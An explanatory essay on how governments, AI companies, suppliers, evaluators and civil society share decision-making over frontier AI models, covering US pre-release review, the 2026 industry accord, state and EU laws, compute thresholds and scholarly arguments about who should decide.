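# How governments, companies and civil society share authority over frontier AI

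## Who decides what about a frontier AI model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. A few companies build these models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Before the public can use one, someone has to supply the chips, choose how to train it, test the result, and decide who may use it and on what conditions. The companies make most of these decisions. But they buy hardware from other firms, must follow the laws of the countries where they work and sell, and need employees, customers and investors who have their own views. Since June 2026, the United States government has also been directly involved in deciding when some models are released and who gets them first.

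Arguments about who controls frontier AI often go wrong because the word "power" covers several things. Authority is the ability to make decisions that others treat as binding. It can come from law, a contract, technical control (whoever runs the servers can switch the model off) or expertise that others accept. *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries* (Kruck 2017) distinguishes being "in authority", which a state can grant, from being "an authority", which rests on knowledge and reputation and which a state cannot simply take back. A person with influence may change what the decider does, but the decider remains free to ignore them.

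Legitimacy is the right to decide, as distinct from the ability to do so. In June 2026, OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the delay and did not dispute the government's ability to obtain it, but he still objected. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that he wrote that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

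### Four degrees of hold

A party can influence a decision without making it. It may be able to block the decision without being able to replace it. For example, a chip supplier that turns down an order can block a training run, but it cannot make the customer train something safer. A party may be able to compel the decider to act against its own wishes, as a court does when it orders a company to hand over documents. It may be able to set conditions for going ahead, such as the price, the safeguards or which customers are served. Or it may only be able to give its views, which the decider is free to ignore.

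These powers have no fixed order of strength. A firm that can block one thing a developer cannot do without may get more from that developer than an agency that can compel a dozen kinds of paperwork. A credible threat to block also often lets whoever makes it set the terms.

### One model, from chip order to withdrawal

Suppose a company in California wants to build a frontier model called Larch. It first needs compute, the computing power used to train and run a model. It orders processors from one of the few firms that design them, or rents time on them from a cloud provider. The supplier decides whether to sell, to whom first and at what price. Governments intervene mainly through export controls, which require a government licence before a technology may pass to foreign countries or persons. The United States has applied them to advanced chips since 2022. They normally don't cover an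 order from one American company to another, so the supplier matters more to Larch at this stage than the government does. A step in the supply chain is a chokepoint when few firms or states control it and others cannot bypass it.

Outsiders have the least influence over a model during training. The developer chooses the data, the length of the run and the behaviour to reward, and few outsiders know what it chose. A cloud provider could in principle cut off the computing power. Governments have written fewer rules for training than for later stages. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites an MIT mapping project which found that regulation clusters around deployment, operation and monitoring. The paper argues that rules therefore arrive after the important design choices have already had effects that courts and agencies find hard to undo. This argument has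 some force for Larch, because a capability learned in training is harder to remove than a product feature.

The company then tests Larch, deciding which tests to run and which outsiders to let in. The US government may ask for access under a voluntary framework set up by an executive order of 2 June 2026. Developers can give agencies access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The government has modest capacity to test models itself. CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story from November 2026. The centre has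 had no permanent director since its last one resigned, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

Private evaluators might fill the gap. On 29 September 2026 six companies (the five developers above and Nvidia, which mainly sells chips) signed an accord with President Trump. Under it each company is to run internal controls on its models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the auditors' reports. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* pointed out that Trump's phrase "morally binding" has no legal counterpart, and that the document contains no penalties, names no supervising agency and does not say who the auditors will be. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers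 of AI accord on Thursday* reported that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. Larch's auditor would therefore have its findings considered by a board committee, but nothing in the accord would let the auditor hold the model back.

A bill before Congress would let the government block the release of some AI models, rather than just make requests of developers. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations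 before releasing the model, but they could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline.

On paper, the developer decides when to release a model, but in the summer of 2026 this became less clear in practice. Altman told his staff that the government would approve access to the GPT-5.6 preview "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. The general launch followed in July, after the Commerce Department reportedly approved it on the basis of further tests, according to Dawn's *OpenAI to unveil GPT-5.6 on Thursday after delaying launch*. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites sources who said that the administration, rather than the laboratories, now chose who got early access. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies'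 releases. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the arrangement as de facto licensing, the lawyer's term for when firms need official approval although no law requires it. For Larch, the sensible assumption is that the government can delay the launch and help choose the first customers, whatever the order provides.

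Once Larch is on sale, the developer writes the terms of use. A large customer can push back on them, and a state can also apply pressure in ways other customers can't. Anthropic kept its terms and refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. The Decoder reported that the company was then officially classified as a supply-chain risk.

Larch consists of weights, the numbers that training produces, which have to be stored on somebody's servers. If the company rents those servers, the cloud provider can attach conditions or end the contract. If the company instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, anyone with enough hardware can host the model, and nearly all later means of controlling it are lost, including the developer's own.

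The last decision is whether to withdraw the model. The developer can switch Larch off at any time, as long as it alone holds the weights. A government can also force a withdrawal. On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic decided to disable both models for all users, including Americans, which turned a restriction on foreign nationals into a general shutdown. The government lifted its restrictions less than three weeks later.

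### The decisions and the actors

An informal actor is a person or group that influences a decision without an office or contract that gives it the right to decide. Examples include an investor who can phone the president, a scientist whom both officials and executives trust, and a group of engineers who say they may leave. Civil society means organised groups outside government and business, such as campaigns, unions, churches, charities and professional bodies.

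The table describes a model like Larch, built in the United States in late 2026, whose developer keeps the weights private. "Decide" marks the party that makes the decision when nobody else intervenes.

| Decision | Governments | Developers | Suppliers | Evaluators and standards bodies | Informal actors | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying compute | Block exports | Set terms as buyers | Decide | No hold | Heard | Heard |
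| Training | Set some terms, more in the EU than in the US | Decide | Block, by withdrawing rented machines | Heard, if invited | Heard | Heard |
| Testing | Heard, under a voluntary framework | Decide | No hold | Heard; set terms where a developer adopts their standard | Heard | Heard |
| Release | Block for a time, or set terms | Decide | Block, if they host | Heard | Heard | Heard |
| Terms of use | Set terms by law; bargain as customers | Decide | Set terms, if they host | Heard | Heard | Heard |
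| Hosting | Block or set terms | Decide, if they own the servers | Decide, if they rent them out | Heard | Heard | Heard |
| Shutdown | Compel | Decide | Compel, by ending service | Heard | Heard | Heard |

The last two columns, for informal actors and civil society, are identical and suggest that neither group has much power. This is partly because the table records only what each party can do by right or through control of machines. It leaves out influence, which is nearly all the power these two groups have. For example, a friend of the president and a petition with a million signatures both count as "heard", although they shouldn't be treated as equals.

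People also need to know what a policy contains before they can influence it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it. A coalition of groups from left and right asked for its release. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), officials gave previews of the framework but largely left out open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use. Taking part in setting technical standards can also be difficult. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting of officials and researchers at which some participants found the processes of ISO, the international standards organisation, hard for civil society and small organisations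 to enter.

### How scholars describe shared authority

Companies, charities and auditors make rules alongside the state in other fields too. Political scientists have studied those fields for decades, and three of their ideas are useful for what follows.

The first is private authority, in which a body outside government makes or enforces rules. *Rethinking Private Authority* (Green, 2014) divides it by origin. States may delegate authority to private bodies, or private bodies may write their own rules and persuade others to adopt them, which Green calls entrepreneurial authority. In an essay for The Regulatory Review, she gives examples from climate policy. Under the Kyoto Protocol, governments delegated the checking of carbon-offset projects to private firms. Two non-governmental organisations wrote the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a method for counting a company's emissions, which became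 the standard without the backing of a treaty.

Green also explains when each form appears. States delegate when the powerful ones agree and a strong central institution can monitor the delegates. Private rule-makers step in on their own when states cannot agree and no such institution exists. In a random sample of 152 environmental treaties from 1902 to 2002, she found that states delegated steadily but sparingly and controlled their agents carefully, while private rules multiplied quickly in the two decades before she wrote. Frontier AI at the end of 2026 looks more like her second case. Companies wrote their own safety policies first, and a president signed the September accord, but it created no supervisor. It is much less certain whether her pattern carries over from carbon accounting to a technology with military uses, because states rarely leave the regulation of weapons to private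 volunteers for long.

Private bodies can also act between those who make a rule and those who must follow it. *Introducing regulatory intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds a third party, the regulatory intermediary, to the usual model of a regulator and a target. The intermediary provides skills or standing that one or both of them lack. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, does not have enough inspectors for all the food that enters the country, so it engages private auditors to monitor imports and empowers other private bodies to accredit the auditors.

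The AI accord departs from this model. It has targets, the six companies, and will soon have intermediaries, the auditors, but it has no regulator with legal powers, and the companies hire the auditors themselves. Kruck's study of credit rating agencies suggests a risk in trying to fix this by giving the auditors official status. Financial regulators relied on the agencies' ratings for decades, came to regard them as dysfunctional after the financial crisis, and then found that they could not do without them. He argues that an intermediary becomes harder to control the more power of its own it had at the start, the more authority the state transferred to it and the longer the state relied on it. All three conditions could hold for a small market of AI evaluators with rare technical skills.

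Polycentric governance, the broadest of the three ideas, is an arrangement with several centres of decision-making, none of which has final authority over everything. Gasser's *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field* takes the concept from the political economist Elinor Ostrom and treats it as a fair description of AI governance for the foreseeable future. The number of centres and instruments is still growing. One framework that Tanner and colleagues discuss sorts AI policy instruments into layers, from abstract to concrete, and grew from eight layers in 2020 to 15 in 2025.

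The legal scholar Julia Black has studied accountability under such conditions. Her cases include the Equator Principles, environmental and social conditions that many banks attach to loans for projects such as dams and pipelines. No single organisation issues, interprets or revises them; the banks apply them to their borrowers and to themselves. Black (2008), in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, calls this the problem of "many hands". When one body sets a standard and another enforces it, each can fairly decline to answer for the other's part. If Larch did serious harm, its developer could point to a clean audit, the auditor could point to the limits of its contract, and the government could say that its review was voluntary.

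For Black, a regulator is legitimate when both those it governs and those on whose behalf it governs believe it has the right to govern. They may believe this because the regulator serves their interests, because they approve of its aims or procedures, or because they cannot imagine things otherwise. Acceptance based on interest is the least durable. This matters for AI because companies have only recently accepted audits and government review, and their acceptance may last only while it suits them. Belief in a regulator's right to govern does not settle who ought to decide, and opinion on that question is divided.

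Four views have serious defenders. The first is that governments should have the final say, because only they can bind everyone and answer to voters. The second is that companies make the real decisions, so reform has to target them as well as governments. The third is that private regulators should do the daily work under public supervision. These would include self-regulatory organisations, through which an industry sets and enforces rules for its own members. The fourth is that civil society should act as a counterweight to both governments and companies. Much of the disagreement is about six questions that events have begun to answer: whether a government can stop a frontier model; whether companies keep safety promises that put them at a disadvantage; whether outside evaluators can block a model; how much people decide through personal access and informal advice; when employees, campaigners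 and voters have changed a decision; and whether a concentrated supply chain strengthens governments or companies.

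## The case for leaving the final say to governments

People who hold this view accept that companies will keep building and testing models and that private auditors may check much of the work, but they want a public authority that can overrule both.

Supporters of leaving the final say to governments argue mainly that only a government can lawfully force a company to do something. An auditor can refuse to sign a report and a customer can leave, but neither can fine a developer or order it to take a model off the market. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) expects that accredited private verifiers may one day help examine developers, but it still wants the government as a backstop that "alone imposes every binding consequence".

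A law also binds every firm at once. A developer that holds back a model to make it safer may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay on 30 November that only legislation could ensure that companies comply widely, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

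Governments are also accountable to voters, who can remove them but can't remove a company's chief executive. OpenAI accepts this argument in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for a federal law, which says that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules. The blueprint adds that the US government has resources no company can copy, such as classified intelligence and expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, goes further, arguing from the same expertise in the committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* that federal agencies and the National Laboratories must take the lead in testing frontier models.

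But accountability to voters works slowly. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Congress has still not passed a federal law on frontier AI.

### States as gatekeepers

Daugirdas argues in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* that private actors take part in global governance only where states let them, and that states can withdraw that permission. She disagrees that governments have already lost control to the companies that own the models and employ the people who understand them. She acknowledges that private actors have gained a great deal of access. By one estimate she cites, 56 percent of international organisations gave them some way to take part in 1990, and more than 90 percent did two decades later. Her claim is about who decides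 in practice, and she treats who should decide as a separate question.

In several of Daugirdas's cases, private bodies expand and states then push back. By 2012 the Gates Foundation was giving the World Health Organization more money than any member state except the United States, nearly all of it earmarked for projects the foundation had chosen. Developing countries then led a push for rules on how the organisation deals with foundations, companies and charities. In accounting, professional associations from ten countries created a board to write financial reporting standards, which more than a hundred countries had adopted by 2010. As more states gave the standards legal effect, critics objected that the board left out non-commercial interests, and it came under a new monitoring body that states control. In 2021 the Chinese government's crackdown on the country's digital platforms wiped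 out a trillion dollars of market value. Daugirdas also counts the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk as an example of states pushing back. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who defended the decision, said that the company did not get to make the rules: "Congress makes the rules, the president signed them, we execute them."

These cases differ in what they show. States gained supervision of the accounting board, but the board still writes the standards. Daugirdas does not show that the Gates Foundation lost influence after the new rules, and she concedes that private actors' presence is easier to establish than their effect. Her description of states as gatekeepers also fits international organisations better than it fits AI. States decide who can take part in the World Health Organization, but a company can train a model without anyone's invitation. China's crackdown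 is the closest precedent for AI, and few democracies could or would repeat it. Kruck's rating agencies are a counterexample, because regulators could not do without them. The record doesn't show that states always take power back, but it does count against the idea that private actors keep whatever power they gain.

### How much power, and for which officials

Those who want government to have the final say disagree about whether that authority should belong to a president, a legislature, courts or an agency.

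The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the executive may sometimes need to stop a model, but objects to a president doing so in secret and without a statute. Under the present arrangement, it argues, an administration could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model and exclude the Democratic National Committee. The administration could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. The think tank wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

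De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds and deadlines, from discretion, which depends on relationships. She points out that export rules have long included published limits, such as the bit length of encryption, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The government could therefore disclose which models it will review and still keep its tests secret.

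Cantwell's plan for checking models before release, set out in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write enforceable safety standards. Developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets them. They would also have to give testers the access they need and report serious incidents, according to MeriTalk. Cantwell is in line to chair the committee when Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* objects that she does not say whether officials could pull a model from the market. It also notes that NIST's standards are usually voluntary, and that making them a condition of release would create something like a drug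 regulator for AI, which Cantwell's supporters may well want.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. The Standard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the government, with a judge's approval, block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable", but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the summer.

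OpenAI's blueprint gives officials the least power over a release. Once it had the staff and skill, the Commerce Department's testing centre would have to evaluate the most capable models before the public could use them. It would then recommend safeguards, but it could not approve or block a release, and a developer could go ahead without penalty if the centre missed its deadline. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. OpenAI therefore wants governments to write the rules but developers to keep the decision about each model, which gives governments less power than the blueprint's opening pages suggest.

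This is still a change from what OpenAI proposed in 2023. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares that proposal with four other American ones. It looks at who would have primary oversight, defined as maintaining shared infrastructure, supervising the regulatory work and enforcing it when firms do not comply. Four of the five proposals give most of that work to government, while OpenAI's gave it to industry, mainly to its own teams and a safety board it shared with Microsoft.

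The four proposals that favour government hand out the remaining tasks differently:

| Proposal | Government's part | Tasks for others |
|---|---|---|
| *Zero Trust AI Governance*, from three civil society groups (2023) | Agencies enforce existing law; Congress bans some practices | Developers prove compliance; auditors get full access to systems and data |
| *Frontier AI Regulation*, by 24 scholars (2023) | Demands disclosures, audits firms, licenses the riskiest models | Experts and consumer representatives help write standards; developers try them out |
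| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Attorney general sues; a state agency updates the definitions | Developers hire auditors; data centre operators check customers and can cut them off |
| Four senators' framework (2024) | An oversight body issues tiered licences | Chip and cloud providers report large purchases and screen customers |

Narayanan and colleagues examined what each of the five plans assumes. Four assume that government has the talent for technical jobs such as writing standards, four that auditors exist who can examine frontier systems, and four that developers can turn general guidance into practice. Narayanan and colleagues warn that their small sample does not represent whole sectors. Still, the assumption about talent weakens the case for government, because the Commerce Department's testing centre has a small budget. The senators' framework also names no penalty for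 breaking its rules.

### What the laws already allow

The European Union, California, New York and China all have laws that reach frontier developers, but they give officials very different powers.

The EU AI Act gives developers of every general-purpose model duties such as keeping technical documents, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and it can fine a company that refuses.

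California's SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its framework, but the law gives no official the power to hold back a model. New York's RAISE Act is similar. An earlier version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislators dropped that ban in their final deal.

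China's Interim Measures for generative AI services require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public a service that could shape opinion. In practice, a public chatbot needs the regulator's clearance before launch. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works, and they can order a service to stop. The rules also require outputs to uphold "core socialist values". A state with the final say will use it for its own purposes, which may go beyond safety.

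| Law | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers | Fines | Restriction or recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 | All general-purpose models, with more duties above 10^25 operations or by designation | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Models above 10^26 operations; the main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in revenue | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
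| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
| China's Interim Measures | In force since August 2023 | Generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China | Under data and cybersecurity laws | Yes, by suspending the service |

For a developer with $20 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. California would need to prove 600 separate violations to reach the same sum.

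The United States has no federal equivalent of these laws. When its government suspended two Anthropic models in June 2026, it used export controls, which Congress did not design for chatbots.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

If the strength of law is that it binds everyone equally, fifty different sets of state laws look like a defect. President Trump and Senator Ted Cruz have both argued this. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) describes Cruz quoting the president's wish to end a "patchwork" of state rules. Earlier that year, Cruz had tried to ban state AI regulation through a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state's statute.

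More attempts followed in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. A dispute began at once over preemption, where federal law displaces state law. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called it a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to pair preemption with a duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models. Anthropic's draft bill would also override some state laws, although the company had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law".

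None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, so the state statutes stand. The new Congress may try again, but Wiblin expects that the president would veto a strong bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56, and 290 in the House, where they will have at least 250.

OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state frontier laws once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) replied that preemption takes effect quickly, while the evaluation methods and certified assessors meant to replace state law do not yet exist and will take years to build. In the meantime, developers could face neither state law nor a working federal replacement. This is a strong objection to passing preemption and the federal framework in one bill, though delaying the start of preemption would answer most of it.

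### The model under the threshold

A government can use its powers only on models its laws cover. California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual computer calculations. That threshold seemed a fair way to identify the most powerful models when legislators chose it.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less, many of them considerably less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. The figure already includes the later stages of training, as the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes. A commenter there observed that the wording does not rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

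Suppose Larch, the imaginary model from the previous section, took 6 × 10^25 operations to train. That is six times the level at which European law presumes systemic risk, so its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It is also 40 percent below the threshold in California's SB 53, so the developer need not publish a release report for Larch or cover it in the safety framework, and an accident with Larch would not count as a reportable incident. If the company has never started training a model above that threshold, SB 53 does not apply to it at all, however high its revenue.

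Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently.

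A lower number would bring Larch back in, but also weaker models from less efficient developers, and it would work only until the best developers became ten times more efficient again. SB 1047 would have let a state agency update its definition from 2027, whereas SB 53 only lets a state department recommend changes to the legislature. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that even a regulator with the power to update such criteria could easily keep up.

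One proposal would have the law cover large developers instead of particular models, much as financial regulation covers banks. The House draft from June took a step in that direction by defining large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue. Under a rule based only on the company, Larch's compute would no longer matter. The weakness is that such a rule could miss a new company with little revenue that builds something dangerous.

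Another option is to measure the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text before later training teaches it to solve problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of loss with scores on a general capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137. A limit at 0.89 would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to the more capable o3. Kaplan prefers a mix of measures that includes capability tests after training and outside auditors inside the company.

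Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about, but they give results only after the model is built. A developer can estimate compute before training starts. The EU uses both. It presumes that a model above its compute threshold qualifies, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its benchmark performance and number of users. China's rules apply to models in public use, so they cover a popular chatbot of any size but not a model that a company keeps for its own researchers.

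The threshold problem is therefore a fault in particular statutes, and legislators can fix it by using more than one trigger. The lack of information behind it is harder to fix. Developers generally keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's. The public learned how many leading models might fall below the threshold in California's law only after the law had been in force for eleven months, and only because Anthropic chose to publish its figure. The EU AI Act requires developers to record training compute in documents that the Commission can demand.

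## The case that companies are the real decision-makers

Anthropic decided for itself whether to publish its compute figure, and people who see companies as the real decision-makers think most of frontier AI works this way. Some of them mean only that companies make the important decisions today, while others believe companies should lead. The two claims are easy to confuse, but someone can believe that companies decide and still wish they didn't.

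### What companies decide today

In *Silicon Sovereigns*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) argues that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power, rather than between East and West or North and South. Machine learning developed in publicly funded universities, but by 2022 companies were releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. Outside the EU, governments have hesitated to pass new laws in case developers go elsewhere. When they have used existing laws, such as antitrust law, the companies have had far better legal teams. Chesterman compares the companies to the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of global trade and had its own army. He grants that today's firms have less economic and military power, but thinks their cultural and political influence is arguably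 greater.

In October 2026 he made the claim more precise in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman 2026), a review of a book by Matthijs Maas on the global governance of AI. He writes that companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it. He complains that Maas uses the word "we" more than 400 times without explaining why the people who hold power would do what "we" should. The United Nations' Global Digital Compact of 2024 illustrates the difficulty, since member states committed to bringing their technology laws into line with international law but only called on companies to respect human rights.

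The claim is strongest for decisions about training, which the developer of Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, made almost alone. It is weaker for decisions about release, because by October 2026 the US government had delayed GPT-5.6 and forced Anthropic to suspend two models. Chesterman mentions the government's new pre-release review of models, but he puts "regulation" in quotation marks because the review is voluntary. This understates the review's influence, since OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back anyway.

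Chesterman concedes that states keep "formidable coercive and regulatory capacities". American export controls on chips, for instance, limit who can get the compute to train a frontier model. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended controls to the weights of some closed models, but the next administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it. Chesterman takes the reversal as a sign of how contingent state power is. It can also support the opposite conclusion, because a government that chooses to give up a power can usually take it back. On either reading, companies make the decisions unless a government chooses to step in.

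If companies are the real decision-makers, a treaty or a new agency will have no effect on many of the important decisions unless it changes what happens inside companies. Governments can still make those changes by law, but a law should then be judged by what it would require a particular executive to do on the day before a training run.

### The argument that companies should lead

In a 2018 talk, Jade Leung, then an Oxford doctoral student studying the politics of emerging technologies, argued that AI companies should lead the early stages of AI governance. She accepted the usual case for states: people regard them as the only legitimate political authorities, only they can pass laws, and they exist partly to provide public goods that nobody else will. But she had practical objections. Because AI crosses borders, much of it falls outside any one state's authority. Legislation doesn't account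 for how a technology changes. Officials also lack the expertise to judge where an uncertain technology is heading, so they either clamp down out of fear or do too little too late. Companies at the frontier, she argued, see developments first, employ the people who understand them, and already operate in many countries.

Leung assumed that companies want profit, and argued that this can push them towards the public interest. A company that stays out of governance may end up with rules it hates, as biotechnology firms did with blanket bans and export controls, so it has a business reason to do early what a sensible regulator would ask for. Customers and employees can also hurt a company that offends them, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all recently faced such a backlash. Companies also need working markets and a stable society.

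She also had precedents for companies acting first and the state adopting what they had built. Companies that make synthetic DNA began voluntarily screening orders for malicious uses, and a couple of years later the US government made the practice its policy. IBM and the security firm RSA did much of the early work that brought strong encryption to market, and much of that work became the American standard and then spread abroad.

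One reader of the transcript replied that Leung had made a straw man of regulation, because governments can set goals and let companies choose the methods, provided the companies show they have taken suitable precautions. The reader gave Britain's nuclear regulator as an example. This answers much of Leung's point about speed, because a rule about outcomes doesn't go out of date with each new model.

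*Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), Leung's own doctoral thesis, complicates the case further. She studied aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States, which she chose for their broad uses, great economic value and serious consequences for national security. In her model, such a technology goes through three phases: early promise, commercial spread, and consolidation and conflict. As it matures, the state tries to stop firms and researchers from passing knowledge and products to foreign adversaries. Applied to AI, the model predicts tighter legal limits on companies, more pressure on them to serve national defence, and growing state control through tools such as export controls.

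Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the export-control order against its models fit much of this prediction. Three American technologies aren't enough to establish a general law, and Leung found that her model captured much of their history, but not all. Still, she named export controls as an instrument seven years before the government used them on Anthropic.

The talk and the thesis are compatible, because the talk is about the formative stage of governance and the thesis also covers what comes later. But together they imply that the case for company leadership applies only to the formative stage. Anyone who makes that case at the end of 2026 has to explain why AI governance is still at that stage when four major laws have been enacted.

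### Why deciding is not a reason to lead

Chesterman accepts that companies make the decisions but treats this as the problem, so a case for company leadership has to show why they should make them. The obvious reason is that developers know more about their models than anyone else. That is a good reason to consult them, or to require them to share what they know, but it justifies giving them the final say only if the knowledge can't reach anyone else in time to be useful. This may sometimes be true in AI, where a new model can appear before outsiders have understood the previous one. But companies also choose to keep some of that knowledge secret, which seems a poor reason to give them more authority.

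The argument from incentives has a more serious problem. In Leung's account, companies behave well partly to head off costly regulation, and that motive lasts only while they believe a government could impose it. This kind of company leadership therefore depends on a state strong enough to take over, and it gets worse if the state steps back.

The strongest evidence against leaving the lead to companies is that they could not coordinate to slow their own competition. Leung defines governance as a way to solve collective action problems, in which each party acting alone does something that all of them would rather avoid. In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies described such a problem among themselves. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) recounts how Dario Amodei wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models, and how Sam Altman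 and Elon Musk agreed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction right. Yet each company could slow only itself, even though the companies had the knowledge, speed and global reach that Leung credits them with.

An audience member asked Leung about democracy, since nobody votes for the people who run AI companies. She answered that one might trade some democracy for speed and better-designed rules. She said she had not worked out what the public could do if a company went the wrong way. Chesterman describes the same gap from the user's side. Users have an interest in restraint but lack the leverage to bring it about, and the companies that have that leverage don't want to limit their profits.

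### Who decides inside a company

Saying that "the company" decides also leaves open who within it decides. In November 2023 the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive. The board had the legal right to do so, but he was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. Chesterman quotes the verdict of several commentators: "The money always wins."

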